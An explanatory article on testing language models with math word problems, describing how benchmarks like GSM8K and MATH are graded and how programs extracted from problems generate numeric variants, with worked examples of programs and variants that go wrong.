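# Testing language models on math word problems with programs extracted from the problems

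## What one correct answer can and cannot show

A math word problem describes a small situation in ordinary language and asks for a number. Researchers use large collections of such problems to measure how well language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reason. They give a model each problem, compare its answer with a stored correct answer, called the gold answer, and report the share it gets right. A fixed set of questions with one gold answer each is called a static benchmark. Since 2024 several research groups have added a second test. They turn a problem into a short program, run the program on other numbers, rewrite the question to match, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

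*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem about Beth, who bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. The task is to find how many cookies each person gets. Four batches of two dozen make eight dozen, or 96 cookies, and dividing 96 by 16 gives each person 6.

A model can get 6 by doing this calculation, or by recalling the answer if the problem and its answer were in its training text. It can also add the first two numbers in the question, 4 + 2, which makes no sense for sharing cookies but gives the gold answer. A grader who sees only the 6 cannot tell which of these the model did.

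Now let Beth bake three batches of four dozen. The proper calculation gives 144 cookies and 9 for each person, the remembered answer is still 6, and the sum is 7, so one changed version separates all three. Not every change would do. If Beth bakes two batches of four dozen, the proper calculation, the memory and the sum all give 6 again. (With 16 people, 4 and 2 in either order are the only positive whole numbers for which adding works.)

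Recalling the 6 and adding 4 to 2 are both shortcuts, meaning ways to the right answer that do not follow from the quantities and relations in the problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as reliance on superficial cues, such as a keyword or an overlap in wording, which makes a model right for the wrong reason until a harder test exposes it. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. It makes recall possible but does not prove that the model recalled the answer, since a model may have been trained on Beth's problem and still work it out. The same paper cites an extreme case from 2023, in which training a model directly on a test set produced nearly perfect accuracy on it.

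### GSM8K and MATH

Beth's problem comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of almost 8,800 grade-school problems that Cobbe and colleagues built at OpenAI. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Paid contractors wrote the problems and were told not to reuse a setting or a template. Other contractors then solved the problems again, and the team fixed or discarded any problem where the answers disagreed.

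The released version of GSM8K has 7,473 problems in its training split, which developers may use to teach a model, and 1,319 in its test split, which they should keep for measuring it. But Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sampled 2,000 GSM8K problems for *ReasonAgain*, an early test with programs extracted from the problems. That is more than the test split holds, so at least a third of the sample must come from the training split, which a developer may legitimately have used to train a model.

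MATH is the harder collection. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gathered 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, and sorted them into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one sample problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is seven, because there are six pairs of different colors and one yellow pair. For a rough human comparison, they gave university students an hour to solve 20 of the test problems without a calculator. A student who does not like mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Language models at the time solved between 3.0 and 6.9 percent of the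 test problems.

MATH and GSM8K are now both close to solved. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8 percent on MATH in 2024, according to the HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. On January 9, 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a 500-problem sample of MATH, with 96.4 percent. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that leading models already scored about 95 percent on GSM8K in early 2025.

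The last few percent of GSM8K questions that models miss are partly explained by errors in the benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 of the questions to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They removed 26 as badly written and corrected the gold answer of one more. Those 27 questions are 9 percent of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 5 percent. One of the discarded problems refers to ten stalls of cows at the start and twenty at the end. Models still made real errors on elementary word problems after the cleaning, and a few of these failures have lasted a long time. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong in May 2026. It is something of a trick question, and people get it wrong too.

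### Grading the answer and grading the steps

GSM8K and MATH are usually graded on the final answer alone. For GSM8K the rule can be very simple. The experiments in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) take the last number in the model's output and count the response as correct if it equals the gold answer exactly. If the gold answer is 6, "each of the 16 people gets 6" passes but "6 for each of the 16 people" fails. MATH needs more care because its answers include fractions, polynomials and matrices. Models put the final answer inside a marked box, and the grader accepts equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2 or a factorized polynomial with its factors in a different order.

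Grading only the final answer takes little effort, and two graders will nearly always agree, but it misses wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues ran into this problem in 2021, when they trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a written solution was correct. They labeled the training solutions by final answer alone, and they concede that some of the solutions labeled correct used flawed reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that it is unclear how far such benchmarks test mathematical reasoning, however hard their problems are, because memorization or pattern-matching can also produce the answers.

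A wrong answer can also be mistaken for a lack of understanding, though this mistake gets less attention. Vals AI prints a model's response to a trigonometry problem from MATH that asks for the sum of three terms. The response rewrites the sum correctly with a standard identity and lists three intermediate values (7.547, 1.420 and 0.031), but adds them up to 8 instead of about 9. It answers 11 where the correct value is 12, and gets no credit. A grader that checks only the final answer gives this response the same score as a completely confused one. This matters for any test that changes the numbers in a problem, because a model can make an arithmetic error on each new set of numbers even when its method is right.

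The alternative is to grade the written steps. Most models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Researchers first asked for these steps because they usually raise accuracy, although the early evidence was mixed. When Cobbe and colleagues trained one of their smaller models to give the answer directly, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. But in the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse on MATH when the models wrote out a solution first. Recent reasoning models are trained to write these steps without being prompted.

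Researchers often add self-consistency, which means sampling several chains of thought for the same question and taking the majority final answer. Yu and colleagues, for instance, used five samples per question, generated with some randomness. This method helps with mistakes that vary between samples, but not with a mistake that every sample repeats. For example, if all five samples mistakenly add 4 and 2, the majority answer will be 6.

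A grader who reads the chain of thought can catch the calculation error in Beth's problem, but a problem usually has more than one good solution. The GSM8K solution to Beth's problem computes a total of 96 cookies. A model could instead write that eight dozen cookies shared among 16 people is half a dozen each, or 6, without ever computing 96. A grader that compares steps with the stored solution would mark this down. Grading without a stored solution means judging every step on its merits, which for thousands of problems requires paying experts or trusting another model. Yu and colleagues object that a model used as a grader has its own biases and may reject solutions that differ from the ones it expects.

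Among five samples that Cobbe and colleagues picked by hand, their verifier gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning but a correct final answer, which final-answer grading would have accepted. It also gave a low score to an entirely correct solution, possibly because the problem contained both "4 times" and "4 potatoes". Five hand-picked samples show that both results can occur, but not how often.

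### Testing a procedure on several inputs

Programmers have a similar problem with code, and they usually handle it by running a function on several inputs and comparing each output with the correct one. They don't need to read the function, and it can pass even if it solves the task in an unusual way. A function that always returns 6 will pass a test where the correct output is 6, but it will fail tests with any other correct output.

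Yu and colleagues apply the same idea to word problems. The answer to Beth's problem is the number of batches times the dozens per batch times 12, divided by the number of people. Written as code, this calculation is an extracted program: short code derived from one problem that takes the problem's numbers as inputs and returns its answer. Its parameters are the numbers that can change (here 4, 2 and 16, but not 12, since a dozen is always 12). New parameter values give a variant, a new version of the problem whose gold answer the program computes. A model with a correct procedure should answer the variants as well as the original, and the grader needs only the final answers to check this. The model that reasons by half-dozens still answers correctly, but the one that adds batches to dozens gets almost every variant wrong. With five variants per problem, Yu and colleagues found lower accuracy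 on the variants for every model they tried.

A model can pass every variant of a problem with a method that would fail on numbers nobody tried, just as a program can pass all its tests and still contain a bug. How much a variant tests also depends on the problem. If Tom has five yellow marbles instead of three, the answer is still seven, so a model that had merely memorized the seven would pass. Unlike software, language models don't repeat their calculations exactly, so a wrong answer to a variant may come from a faulty method or only from an addition error like the one in the trigonometry problem.

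Researchers changed test questions to see what a model relies on before this method existed. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets. To make them, the creators of existing language benchmarks edited their own test questions by hand, making small changes that usually changed the correct answer. For example, a few new words might turn a favorable film review into an unfavorable one. A model that relies on some surface feature of the review will tend to judge both versions alike.

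In 2021, Arkil Patel and colleagues published SVAMP, which brought this kind of test to arithmetic. They varied simple word problems by asking for a different quantity in the same story, changing a relation so that the solver needed another operation, adding irrelevant numbers, or reordering the information. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) describes SVAMP's aim as exposing shallow heuristics. Many of these changes alter what the solver has to do. A test built from an extracted program keeps the steps fixed and changes only the numbers, so it is narrower and, in principle, easier to pass.

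People who change problems by hand also have to write the new gold answers, and they get some of them wrong. Vendrow and colleagues found a SVAMP problem with 14 bags that hold equal numbers of cookies, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. The question is how many bags of cookies there are. The problem states the answer, 14, but the stored gold answer is 2, the number of cookies in each bag. A program can compute the gold answer for every variant without such errors, if the program itself is correct.

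## How a program is extracted from a problem and checked

The program supplies the gold answer for every variant, so a mistake in the program becomes a mistake in the answer key. Let x₀ be the numbers in the original problem, y₀ its gold answer and f the extracted program. Researchers usually accept f only if f(x₀) = y₀. But f(x) also has to be correct for every other set of values x that a variant might use, and there are no stored answers to check those against.

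### The steps in ReasonAgain

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find how many she sells altogether. The gold answer is 72.

Yu and colleagues leave the programming to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It is the pivot model of their experiment, meaning the model that writes the programs and the new questions, and it is also one of the four models they test. On Natalia's problem their procedure would go like this:

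1. GPT-4o lists the parameters of the problem and names them. The 48 becomes `april`.
2. The name replaces the number in the question, so that Natalia now sells clips to `april` of her friends in April and half as many in May.
3. GPT-4o reads this abstract question, along with a few worked examples, and writes a Python program. The program must contain a function called `answer` that takes the parameters as inputs.
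4. The researchers drop the program if it does not compile.
5. They run it on the original values and drop it if it does not return the gold answer.

A good program for this problem is very short:

```
def answer(april):
    return april + april / 2
```

It returns 72 for an input of 48, so it passes both filters. The second step helps here, because GPT-4o writes the code without seeing 48 or 72 and can't simply copy a number from the original problem into it. (It could still do so from memory, if the problem was in its training data.)

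The first step requires choosing which quantities to make parameters, since "half" is a quantity too. Barker and colleagues use the same problem as their worked example, and their pipeline extracts two parameters, the 48 clips and a divisor of 2. The program is then `april + april / divisor`. They change the values to 30 and 5, which gives a question about selling "a fifth as many" clips in May and a new gold answer of 36. A second parameter allows more kinds of variants but adds ways for a program to be wrong.

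### Where the method comes from

Language models wrote programs to solve word problems before anyone used such programs to test the models. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had a model write its solution as Python code and let a Python interpreter do the calculation. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, solved 72.0 percent of GSM8K this way, against 65.6 percent when it wrote out a chain of thought in words. The result depended on the interpreter, since Codex solved only 23.2 percent when it had to write the program and then state the result itself. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, published the same idea in the same month and reported an average gain of about 12 percent over chain of thought on eight collections of math and financial questions.

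Both methods need each program only once, but Gao and colleagues reused programs to build GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large numbers. They replaced one number in each of the 1,319 test questions with a random integer of up to seven digits, so every question needed a new gold answer. For the 71 percent of questions where the PAL program had returned the right original answer, they ran the same program again with the large number. For the rest, they sampled new programs until one returned the right original answer, and after 100 rounds they worked out the last 50 answers by hand. Accepting a program only if it returns the original answer is the rule f(x₀) = y₀, which ReasonAgain used two years later.

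Accuracy with chain of thought fell from 65.6 percent on GSM8K to about 23 percent on GSM-Hard. In 16 of the 25 cases Gao and colleagues inspected, the written steps were nearly identical for the small and the large numbers, so most of those failures look like arithmetic errors. PAL's accuracy fell much less, to 61.2 percent. That comparison favors PAL somewhat, because PAL's programs supplied most of the gold answers. A program that is wrong for the large number would count as right if Codex wrote it again.

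Gao and colleagues concede that a program can return the right answer without being correct. They read 25 of the programs and found no errors. This is reassuring but not very strong evidence, because if one program in ten were faulty, a sample of 25 would contain no faulty ones about 7 percent of the time.

The step of replacing numbers with names comes from a different line of work. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Unbiased Reasoning in Language Models*, wanted to know whether models can plan a solution without the specific names and numbers in a question. They used yes/no questions, such as whether students at Marist would have to petition to get a rowing team. GPT-4 turned this into a question about "School X" and "Sports Team Y". The model under test saw only the abstract version and wrote a function called `answer` for it, which the researchers then ran with Marist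 and rowing as inputs. (The program could look up facts by putting short questions to the same model.)

All three models did worse this way than with chain of thought on the original questions. GPT-3.5 fell from 71.9 to 63.4 percent, a Llama model from 77.6 to 59.7, and Mixtral from 74.0 to 46.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of abstract reasoning, but the task also tests the ability to write programs. More than a quarter of Mixtral's programs failed to run, which they say explains part of its drop.

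Ben Zhou and Dan Roth co-wrote both this paper and *ReasonAgain*, which keeps the abstract question and the function name but uses the program differently. In the earlier experiment, the tested model wrote the program and lost a point if it was wrong. The pivot model writes the program in ReasonAgain, so an error in it can make every tested model lose a point for a correct answer.

### Three programs that return 72

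Suppose the pivot model produces one of the following three programs for Natalia's problem. All of them pass ReasonAgain's two filters.

| Program | Result for 48 clips in April | Result for 30 clips in April |
|---|---|---|
| `april + april / 2` | 72 | 45 |
| `april + 24` | 72 | 54 |
| `1.5 * 48` | 72 | 72 |

Only the first program gives the right answer, 45, for 30 clips. The second hard-codes the May sales from the original problem, and the third ignores its input. If either becomes the answer key, a model that correctly answers 45 gets no credit. Accuracy on the variants then falls, while accuracy on the original questions stays the same because their gold answers are still correct. Fragile reasoning in the tested model would produce the same pattern of scores.

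Hiding the numbers from the pivot model makes the second and third programs unlikely, but it does not remove every fault of this kind. On Beth's cookie problem, a program that returns `batches + dozens` contains no stored numbers but still passes, because 4 + 2 happens to equal the gold answer of 6. A tested model might take the same shortcut, but here the shortcut is in the answer key.

A subtler case arises when "half" is a parameter. Selling half as many clips is the same as selling half fewer, so a pivot model could wrongly subtract the fraction, writing `april + (april - april / divisor)`, and still get 72. With 30 clips and a divisor of 5, this program returns 54 instead of 36. If "half" is fixed and only the April number can change, the program still gives correct answers. Whether a program is good enough therefore depends on which numbers the researchers intend to change.

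### Further checks

One easy check is to change each parameter in turn and see whether the output changes. This would reject `1.5 * 48`, but not `april + 24`. It would also reject some correct programs. *Executable Functional Abstractions* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example problem in which a triangle has angles of 43 and 67 degrees, and the answer is 90 minus the first angle. A correct program can ignore the second angle and so fail the check.

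Another option is to look for numbers in the code that are missing from the question. This gives a good reason to distrust the 24 in `april + 24`, but the 12 in Beth's program appears in its question only as the word "dozen", so someone has to decide which constants are legitimate. Barker and colleagues instead compare the code with the list of parameters. Their published procedure requires every symbol in the expression to have a definition, which catches undefined names. The reverse rule, that every defined parameter must appear in the expression, would catch `1.5 * 48` but would also wrongly reject the triangle program.

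The most direct check is to run the program on a second set of inputs with a known answer. With 30 clips in April, the total should be 45, and both bad programs fail this test. The second version of Beth's problem, with 9 cookies each, likewise rules out `batches + dozens`. This check requires a second answer for each problem, which could come from a person or a separately written program, although two programs by the same model may share a mistake.

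Zhou and colleagues got such extra answers from the tested model itself. The model generated similar questions about familiar schools and teams and answered each one ten times with chain of thought. The researchers kept the questions on which at least eight answers agreed, ran every candidate program on them, and preferred the programs that matched the agreed answers most often. For the rowing team, one candidate matched only 20 percent of the answers because it never checked whether the school already had the team, while another that did check matched all of them. Choosing programs this way raised accuracy by 9.2 points for Llama and 7.7 for Mixtral, so the extra questions helped the researchers avoid faulty programs.

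The extra answers are not fully reliable, though. On questions with known answers, requiring eight of ten answers to agree raised the Llama model's accuracy from 81.1 to 89.7 percent and kept 73 percent of the questions. In robustness tests, if researchers keep a program only when a model consistently answers new versions of the problem, they also discard some of the problems on which models fail, which are the ones they are looking for.

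The remaining check is to have people read the programs. Yu and colleagues did this for a sample of the cases that had passed both filters and found that some of the programs were wrong.

### Programs written by people and by models

Some research groups avoid the extraction problem by writing the code or templates by hand. For functional MATH, Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues rewrote selected MATH problems as code. For GSM-Symbolic, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K questions into templates with placeholders for the names and numbers. A person who writes a template can consider which numbers make sense and whether the formula holds for all of them. But this is slow, and Khan and colleagues wanted a method that could handle competition mathematics without the manual work.

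They call an extracted program an executable functional abstraction. It is a Python class with a list of parameters and four methods, whereas ReasonAgain uses a single function. The method `original` returns the values from the original problem, `sample` draws new ones at random, `render` writes the question for a given set of values, and `solve` computes the answer. For Natalia's problem, `sample` might draw an even number of clips, `render` would put it into the sentence about April, and `solve` would return that number plus half of it.

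The `sample` method matters more for harder problems, because their parameters constrain one another. In one example from the paper, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of two positive whole numbers with a greatest common divisor of 6 and a least common multiple of 126. The answer is 60. The parameters are 6 and 126, and the two unknown numbers follow from them. The parameters cannot change freely, because the divisor has to divide the multiple. Changing them to 7 and 42 gives a good variant with the answer 35, but 7 and 40 give a problem with no solution.

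A language model writes the whole class. Unlike GPT-4o in ReasonAgain, it is given the original problem with its numbers and a full step-by-step solution. It writes many candidates for each problem, for instance 50, and each candidate must pass five automatic tests. The candidate must contain all the required methods and run without errors. The values it samples must differ from one another, and the same values must always lead to equivalent answers. Given the original values, it must reproduce the original problem and its answer, which is again the condition f(x₀) = y₀.

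Khan and colleagues also used these tests to train the model that writes the programs, a small Llama model. They had it write 10 candidates for each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set (an appendix gives the number as 20), discarded every candidate that failed a test, and trained the model on the rest. They repeated this for five rounds. Before training, the model wrote valid programs for only about 35 percent of precalculus problems. Between the first and the fifth round, the share of programs that passed all the tests rose from 66 to 79 percent on the hardest level of MATH, from 53 to 81 percent in intermediate algebra, and from 66 to 86 percent in geometry. The method also produced some passing programs for olympiad problems, though fewer than for easy sources such as GSM8K.

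These rates measure how often programs pass the tests, and the tests are weaker than they look. A class that computes Natalia's total as `april + 24` passes all five tests. A class that computes it as `1.5 * 48` also passes, because the third test compares the sampled inputs and does not check whether the answers change. Training on programs that pass can also reinforce any fault the tests miss, so a higher pass rate need not mean that more of the programs are correct.

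Faults like this do occur. Khan and colleagues print five programs that passed all the tests, and three of them have a `solve` method that does not solve the general problem:

- A number theory program should find x from two equations about remainders and return the remainder of x². It has the original solution, 12, written into the code and ignores three of its four parameters.
- A probability program picks a random point in a rectangle and should return the chance that x is smaller than y. It divides by the area of the new rectangle but keeps the area of the original triangle. For a rectangle 2 wide and 4 high it returns 1/4, and the correct answer is 3/4.
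- A precalculus program should find two constants in a matrix equation. It takes the two constants as its parameters and returns them unchanged.

A fourth program cuts off everything after the decimal point, which is harmless for the original numbers but wrong for many of the numbers it samples. The five printed examples show that `april + 24` is a realistic mistake, though they are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate an error rate. The model that made these mistakes was given the original solution, including all the intermediate numbers, which it could copy. This is a point in favor of ReasonAgain's abstract questions.

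Khan and colleagues offer other evidence that their programs capture the right method. They showed the Llama model one solved variant before each of 307 of the hardest MATH problems that it usually failed. Its accuracy on the original problems rose from 15.7 to 38.7 percent. In a similar experiment on 1,000 programs, one solved variant raised accuracy on another variant from 14.6 to 31.2 percent. The variants clearly have something in common with the originals. But the researchers chose variants that the model had already answered in agreement with the program, and they compared this with showing no solved problem, so some of the gain may come from seeing any worked solution. Neither experiment tests whether the program's answers are correct on variants where the model gave a different answer.

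Extracting a program is easier for a model when the general rule is already written down. In *EternalMath*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from theorems in recent research papers, which state a result for a whole range of cases and the conditions under which it holds. One of their programs, for example, accepts only prime numbers. The model only has to translate the theorem into code, whereas for a word problem about hair clips it has to infer the rule from a single worked example. Experts derived the answers to 100 randomly chosen *EternalMath* problems themselves and agreed with 98 of the given answers.

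### Which problems survive

ReasonAgain's filters remove a large part of both benchmarks. Yu and colleagues kept 1,121 of 2,000 GSM8K problems (56 percent) and 268 of 1,000 MATH problems (27 percent). They report only these totals, not how many programs failed to compile or how many returned a wrong answer.

They blame part of the loss on the abstraction step, which they say works poorly on some kinds of problems, such as geometry. Khan and colleagues report 86 percent for geometry, which seems at odds with this. But their model was trained for this task and had the full solution to work from, and the 86 percent counts programs that pass the tests, some of which may be as wrong as the rectangle program.

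Stricter checks can leave even fewer problems. Barker and colleagues began with 1,885 GSM8K problems that one strong model had answered correctly, and 732 of them, or 39 percent, passed all their checks. This rate is not directly comparable with Yu and colleagues' because it also includes losses from rewriting the question, a step that comes after Yu and colleagues count. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two older collections of shorter and more regular word problems, the same pipeline kept 94 and 96 percent. The problems easiest to turn into programs are also the simplest, and Barker and colleagues found that changing the numbers in them hardly affected the models.

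Results from ReasonAgain therefore apply only to the problems that GPT-4o could program, which are a minority of the paper's MATH sample and probably easier than the rest. The selection also affects the four tested models differently, because only GPT-4o is tested on problems that were kept because it wrote code that reaches the gold answer.

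## What makes a new version of a problem valid

A variant can be faulty even when the extracted program is correct, so a model can be marked wrong without making a mistake. The new numbers may make no sense in the story, or the new wording may not match the numbers given to the program.

Barker and colleagues require three things of a variant:

1. It keeps the reasoning of the original problem.
2. It is coherent, and a reader can solve it without seeing the original.
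3. Its gold answer comes from running the program on the new values.

Their variant of Natalia's problem, with 30 clips in April and "a fifth as many" in May, meets all three conditions. May sales still depend on April sales in the same way, a fifth of 30 is a whole number of clips, and the program computes the gold answer, 36. As a counterexample, they give a version in which Natalia sells 30 clips in April and "5 clips in May". This problem makes sense, and its answer is 35. But the 5 is now a number of clips, while the program still uses it as a divisor and returns 36. The two answers are so close that someone reviewing the errors could mistake a correct 35 for an addition error.

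Whether a variant keeps the original reasoning depends on which quantities are parameters of the program. Barker and colleagues classify replacing "half" with "third" as a change of relation, which they leave for future work. Yet their worked example replaces "half" with "a fifth", and this counts as a change of numbers. Both classifications make sense, because the replacement requires a new program if the old one always divides by 2, but only a new input if the divisor is a parameter.

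### How ReasonAgain makes new versions

Once a program has passed the two filters, Yu and colleagues give GPT-4o the question with its original values and ask it to propose five new sets of values, then rewrite the question once for each set. They run the program on each set and use its output as the gold answer. For Natalia's problem, GPT-4o might propose 30, 52, 64, 18 and 100 clips, and the program would return 45, 78, 96, 27 and 150.

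This gave them 5,605 variants of the 1,121 GSM8K problems, or five for each. They report 1,072 variants of the 268 MATH problems, or four for each, and don't explain the difference.

Yu and colleagues describe the new values as valid inputs based on the program and the question. However, their published prompt leaves out the program, and its only requirements are that the values be different and in the same format. It does not require positive numbers, whole numbers of people or values consistent with each other, and Yu and colleagues do not describe a later check for these. GPT-4o is given the question, so it will often choose sensible numbers anyway, but it did not always do so. Yu and colleagues name positive parameters that became negative as one of the two main causes of the errors they found by hand.

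*CogMath* (2025) instructs a model to keep the solution approach and context, and to choose values consistent with the meaning of the original problem. It also uses a second prompt to have a model judge whether only the numbers have changed. In that prompt's example, John adopts a dog and gets 30 percent off a $100 grooming, and a rewritten version fails because he adopts a cat instead. These instructions should help, but a model can ignore them, and the second prompt would not catch an implausible number.

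### Constraints and exact edits

Barker and colleagues divide the work into smaller steps and check the result of each one. Their pivot model is GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. After it has written a program that returns the original gold answer, the procedure continues as follows:

1. GPT-OSS describes each quantity: the words that express it, its role in the story, whether it may change, and any rules for new values. In Natalia's problem, the April number is a whole-number count that may change. The divisor may also change, but it has to remain a relation between the two months.
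2. It proposes new values and wording for them, here 30 and 5, with "a fifth as many" for the 5. Code checks that the values follow the rules and that the fixed quantities have stayed the same.
3. The program computes the new gold answer.
4. GPT-OSS lists the exact passages to replace in the original question. For this variant there are two edits, one for the number of friends in April and one for "half as many".
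5. Code makes the replacements and leaves every other word alone. It rejects the list if a passage does not occur in the original or if two passages overlap.
6. Further checks confirm that the new values appear in the question, that the replaced passages are gone, and that the gold answer matches the program.

When a step fails, GPT-OSS gets a limited number of new attempts before the researchers drop the problem.

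The code makes all replacements at fixed positions in the original text, which prevents errors that a simple search-and-replace would cause. Suppose Beth's 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies should become 2 batches of 4 dozen. Replacing every 4 with a 2 gives 2 batches of 2 dozen, and then replacing every 2 with a 4 gives 4 batches of 4 dozen.

Exact edits also rule out accidental changes such as the one from dog to cat. When GPT-4o rewrites a whole question for ReasonAgain, it can drop a condition or rephrase a relation, but the program's answer will stay the same. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) has a similar weakness. It overwrites a value in the code, such as the number of eggs that go into muffins, and then updates the question. The new gold answer always matches the code, but the question still has to be checked against it.

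### Numbers that do not fit the story

Rules that limit each quantity separately are often not enough to make a new version valid. In a problem that Barker and colleagues take from MultiArith, Vanessa picks 17 carrots and her mother picks 14. Only 24 of the carrots are good, so 7 are bad. Their variant changes the numbers to 18, 15 and 20, which gives 13 bad carrots. If the last number were 40, all three would still be positive whole numbers, but the program would return -7 bad carrots. A rule to prevent this has to compare the number of good carrots with the total. GPT-OSS could write such a rule, but the published checks don't require one. They require the program to return "a valid numeric answer", and -7 may well count as one.

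Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a stricter solution in *Adversarial Math Word Problem Generation*. They wanted to write homework that students can solve but language models cannot, so their problems had to stay sensible. In one of their examples, a class has 6 male students and half as many female students. Changing the 6 to 5 gives 2.5 female students and a class of 7.5, which is easy to spot as impossible. But if the question asked how many pencils the class needs at two per student, the answer would be 15, and checking only the answer would miss the half student.

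Xie and colleagues therefore check every intermediate result as well as the inputs and the answer. They convert the program into a tree with one node for each value or calculation. A node that was positive in the original problem must stay positive, and one that was a whole number must stay whole. A value between 0 and 1 must also stay in that range, which rules out a bucket 150 percent full. It would also rule out a 130 percent discount on John's $100 grooming, which would make the price −$30.

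These rules are sometimes too strict. A price that rises by 50 percent in the original problem could also rise by 150 percent, but the third rule forbids it. The rules are also sometimes too weak, and Xie and colleagues concede that a "28-hour work day" can still pass. Both kinds of mistake occur because the rules don't take into account what the numbers refer to, such as buckets, prices or days.

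It is sometimes unclear whether a fraction makes a new version invalid. *VarBench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2024) discusses a GSM8K question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. A language model proposed any whole number from 1 to 100 for the blue fiber. Human reviewers restricted this to even numbers so that the white fiber would always come in whole bolts. That seems overcautious, since one and a half bolts is a reasonable amount of fiber, even though a fractional number of students would not make sense.

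Excluding the problems that might produce invalid versions avoids the issue but removes many problems. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) excludes every GSM8K problem whose solution contains division or a number that is not whole, because new numbers might require 5 people to split evenly between 2 rooms. This rule would exclude the problems about Beth's cookies and Natalia's clips. *VAR-MATH* (2025), which applies the idea to competition problems, instead stores a range of feasible values with every variable. Separate ranges work well when the variables are independent, but they cannot express that the good carrots must not outnumber the carrots picked.

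Qian and colleagues had people review all the ranges and programs for GSM8K, and the reviewers changed about 60 percent of the ranges. The share of invalid variants could have been smaller, because a flawed range can still contain valid values, such as the even numbers that made up half of the robe's original range, and some of the changes may have been unnecessary. The reviewers also corrected about 15 percent of the programs, although every program had already returned the original gold answer. These program errors are more worrying for a test that only checks whether programs return that answer.

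Xie and colleagues also want a variant to be about as difficult as the original, which is not one of Barker and colleagues' three conditions. A problem from Qian and colleagues shows why someone might add it. Marisa gets $5 a day, buys four lollipops for 25 cents each and saves the rest, which comes to $20 after five days. In the variant she gets $68 a day, buys five lollipops for 52 cents each and saves for 76 days. The steps are the same and the gold answer of $4,970.40 is correct, but the arithmetic is much harder. (The model they quote got the variant wrong for a different reason. It counted the $2.60 that Marisa spends each day as her savings.)

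To keep the difficulty similar, Xie and colleagues' preferred method draws new numbers close to the old ones, so 1,500 might become 1,200 or 1,700. Three people reviewed two variants of each of 30 GSM8K problems, choosing only variants that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. They agreed that the gold answers were correct, and they rated the variants from this method highly for coherence and similar difficulty. Faulty variants should be especially common among those a model gets wrong, so this review is better evidence than a review of a random sample of the same size.

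### Old numbers left in the text

In another problem that Barker and colleagues discuss, the chairs have "a capacity of two people each", and a later phrase is "the rest each had two people". If there are ten chairs and four are empty, there are 12 people. If the capacity changes to three but the second phrase stays the same, the program returns 18, while a careful reader will answer 12 because each occupied chair still has two people.

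This error is particularly misleading because 12 is also the answer to the original problem. A researcher who sees a model give the old answer to a new question will suspect that the model memorized it.

An edit list can handle repeated mentions by including a separate edit for each one. But the published checks require only one edit for each changed quantity, and they look for leftovers only among the passages the list was supposed to replace. If GPT-OSS overlooks the second phrase about the chairs, these checks all pass. Barker and colleagues run a final audit that looks for old wording again, but they do not explain how it would find a passage that no edit covers. They think repeated mentions partly explain why so few GSM8K problems survive their procedure.

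Searching the new question for the old number would find some of these cases, but it would also raise false alarms, because the same number can stand for two different things. If Beth baked two batches of two dozen cookies and only the number of batches changed, the "two" in "two dozen" would have to stay. Xie and colleagues list repeated numbers as one of four kinds of error they found when they checked their programs by hand. A search for numbers would also miss a word like "both", which is wrong once two brothers become three.

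### New numbers that need a different method

Sometimes the new numbers change what the solver has to do, even though the question is coherent and the gold answer is right. In a GSM8K problem printed in *Hint of Pseudo Code (HoPC)* (2023), Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of a week and 1.2 times as much for overtime. She works 45 hours, so she earns $400 plus 5 times $12, or $460.

*CoMAT* (2024), a paper about having models write problems in symbols before solving them, gives a formula for this problem. It adds 40 hours of regular pay to the overtime pay, and it calculates the overtime by subtracting 40 from the hours worked. As a Python program it would be:

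```
def answer(rate, hours):
    return 40 * rate + (hours - 40) * 1.2 * rate
```

The formula works for the one problem it was written to solve. The program returns 460 for 45 hours and would pass ReasonAgain's filters. For 35 hours, however, it calculates Eliza's pay for 40 regular hours and subtracts pay for 5 overtime hours, which gives $340 instead of the correct $350.

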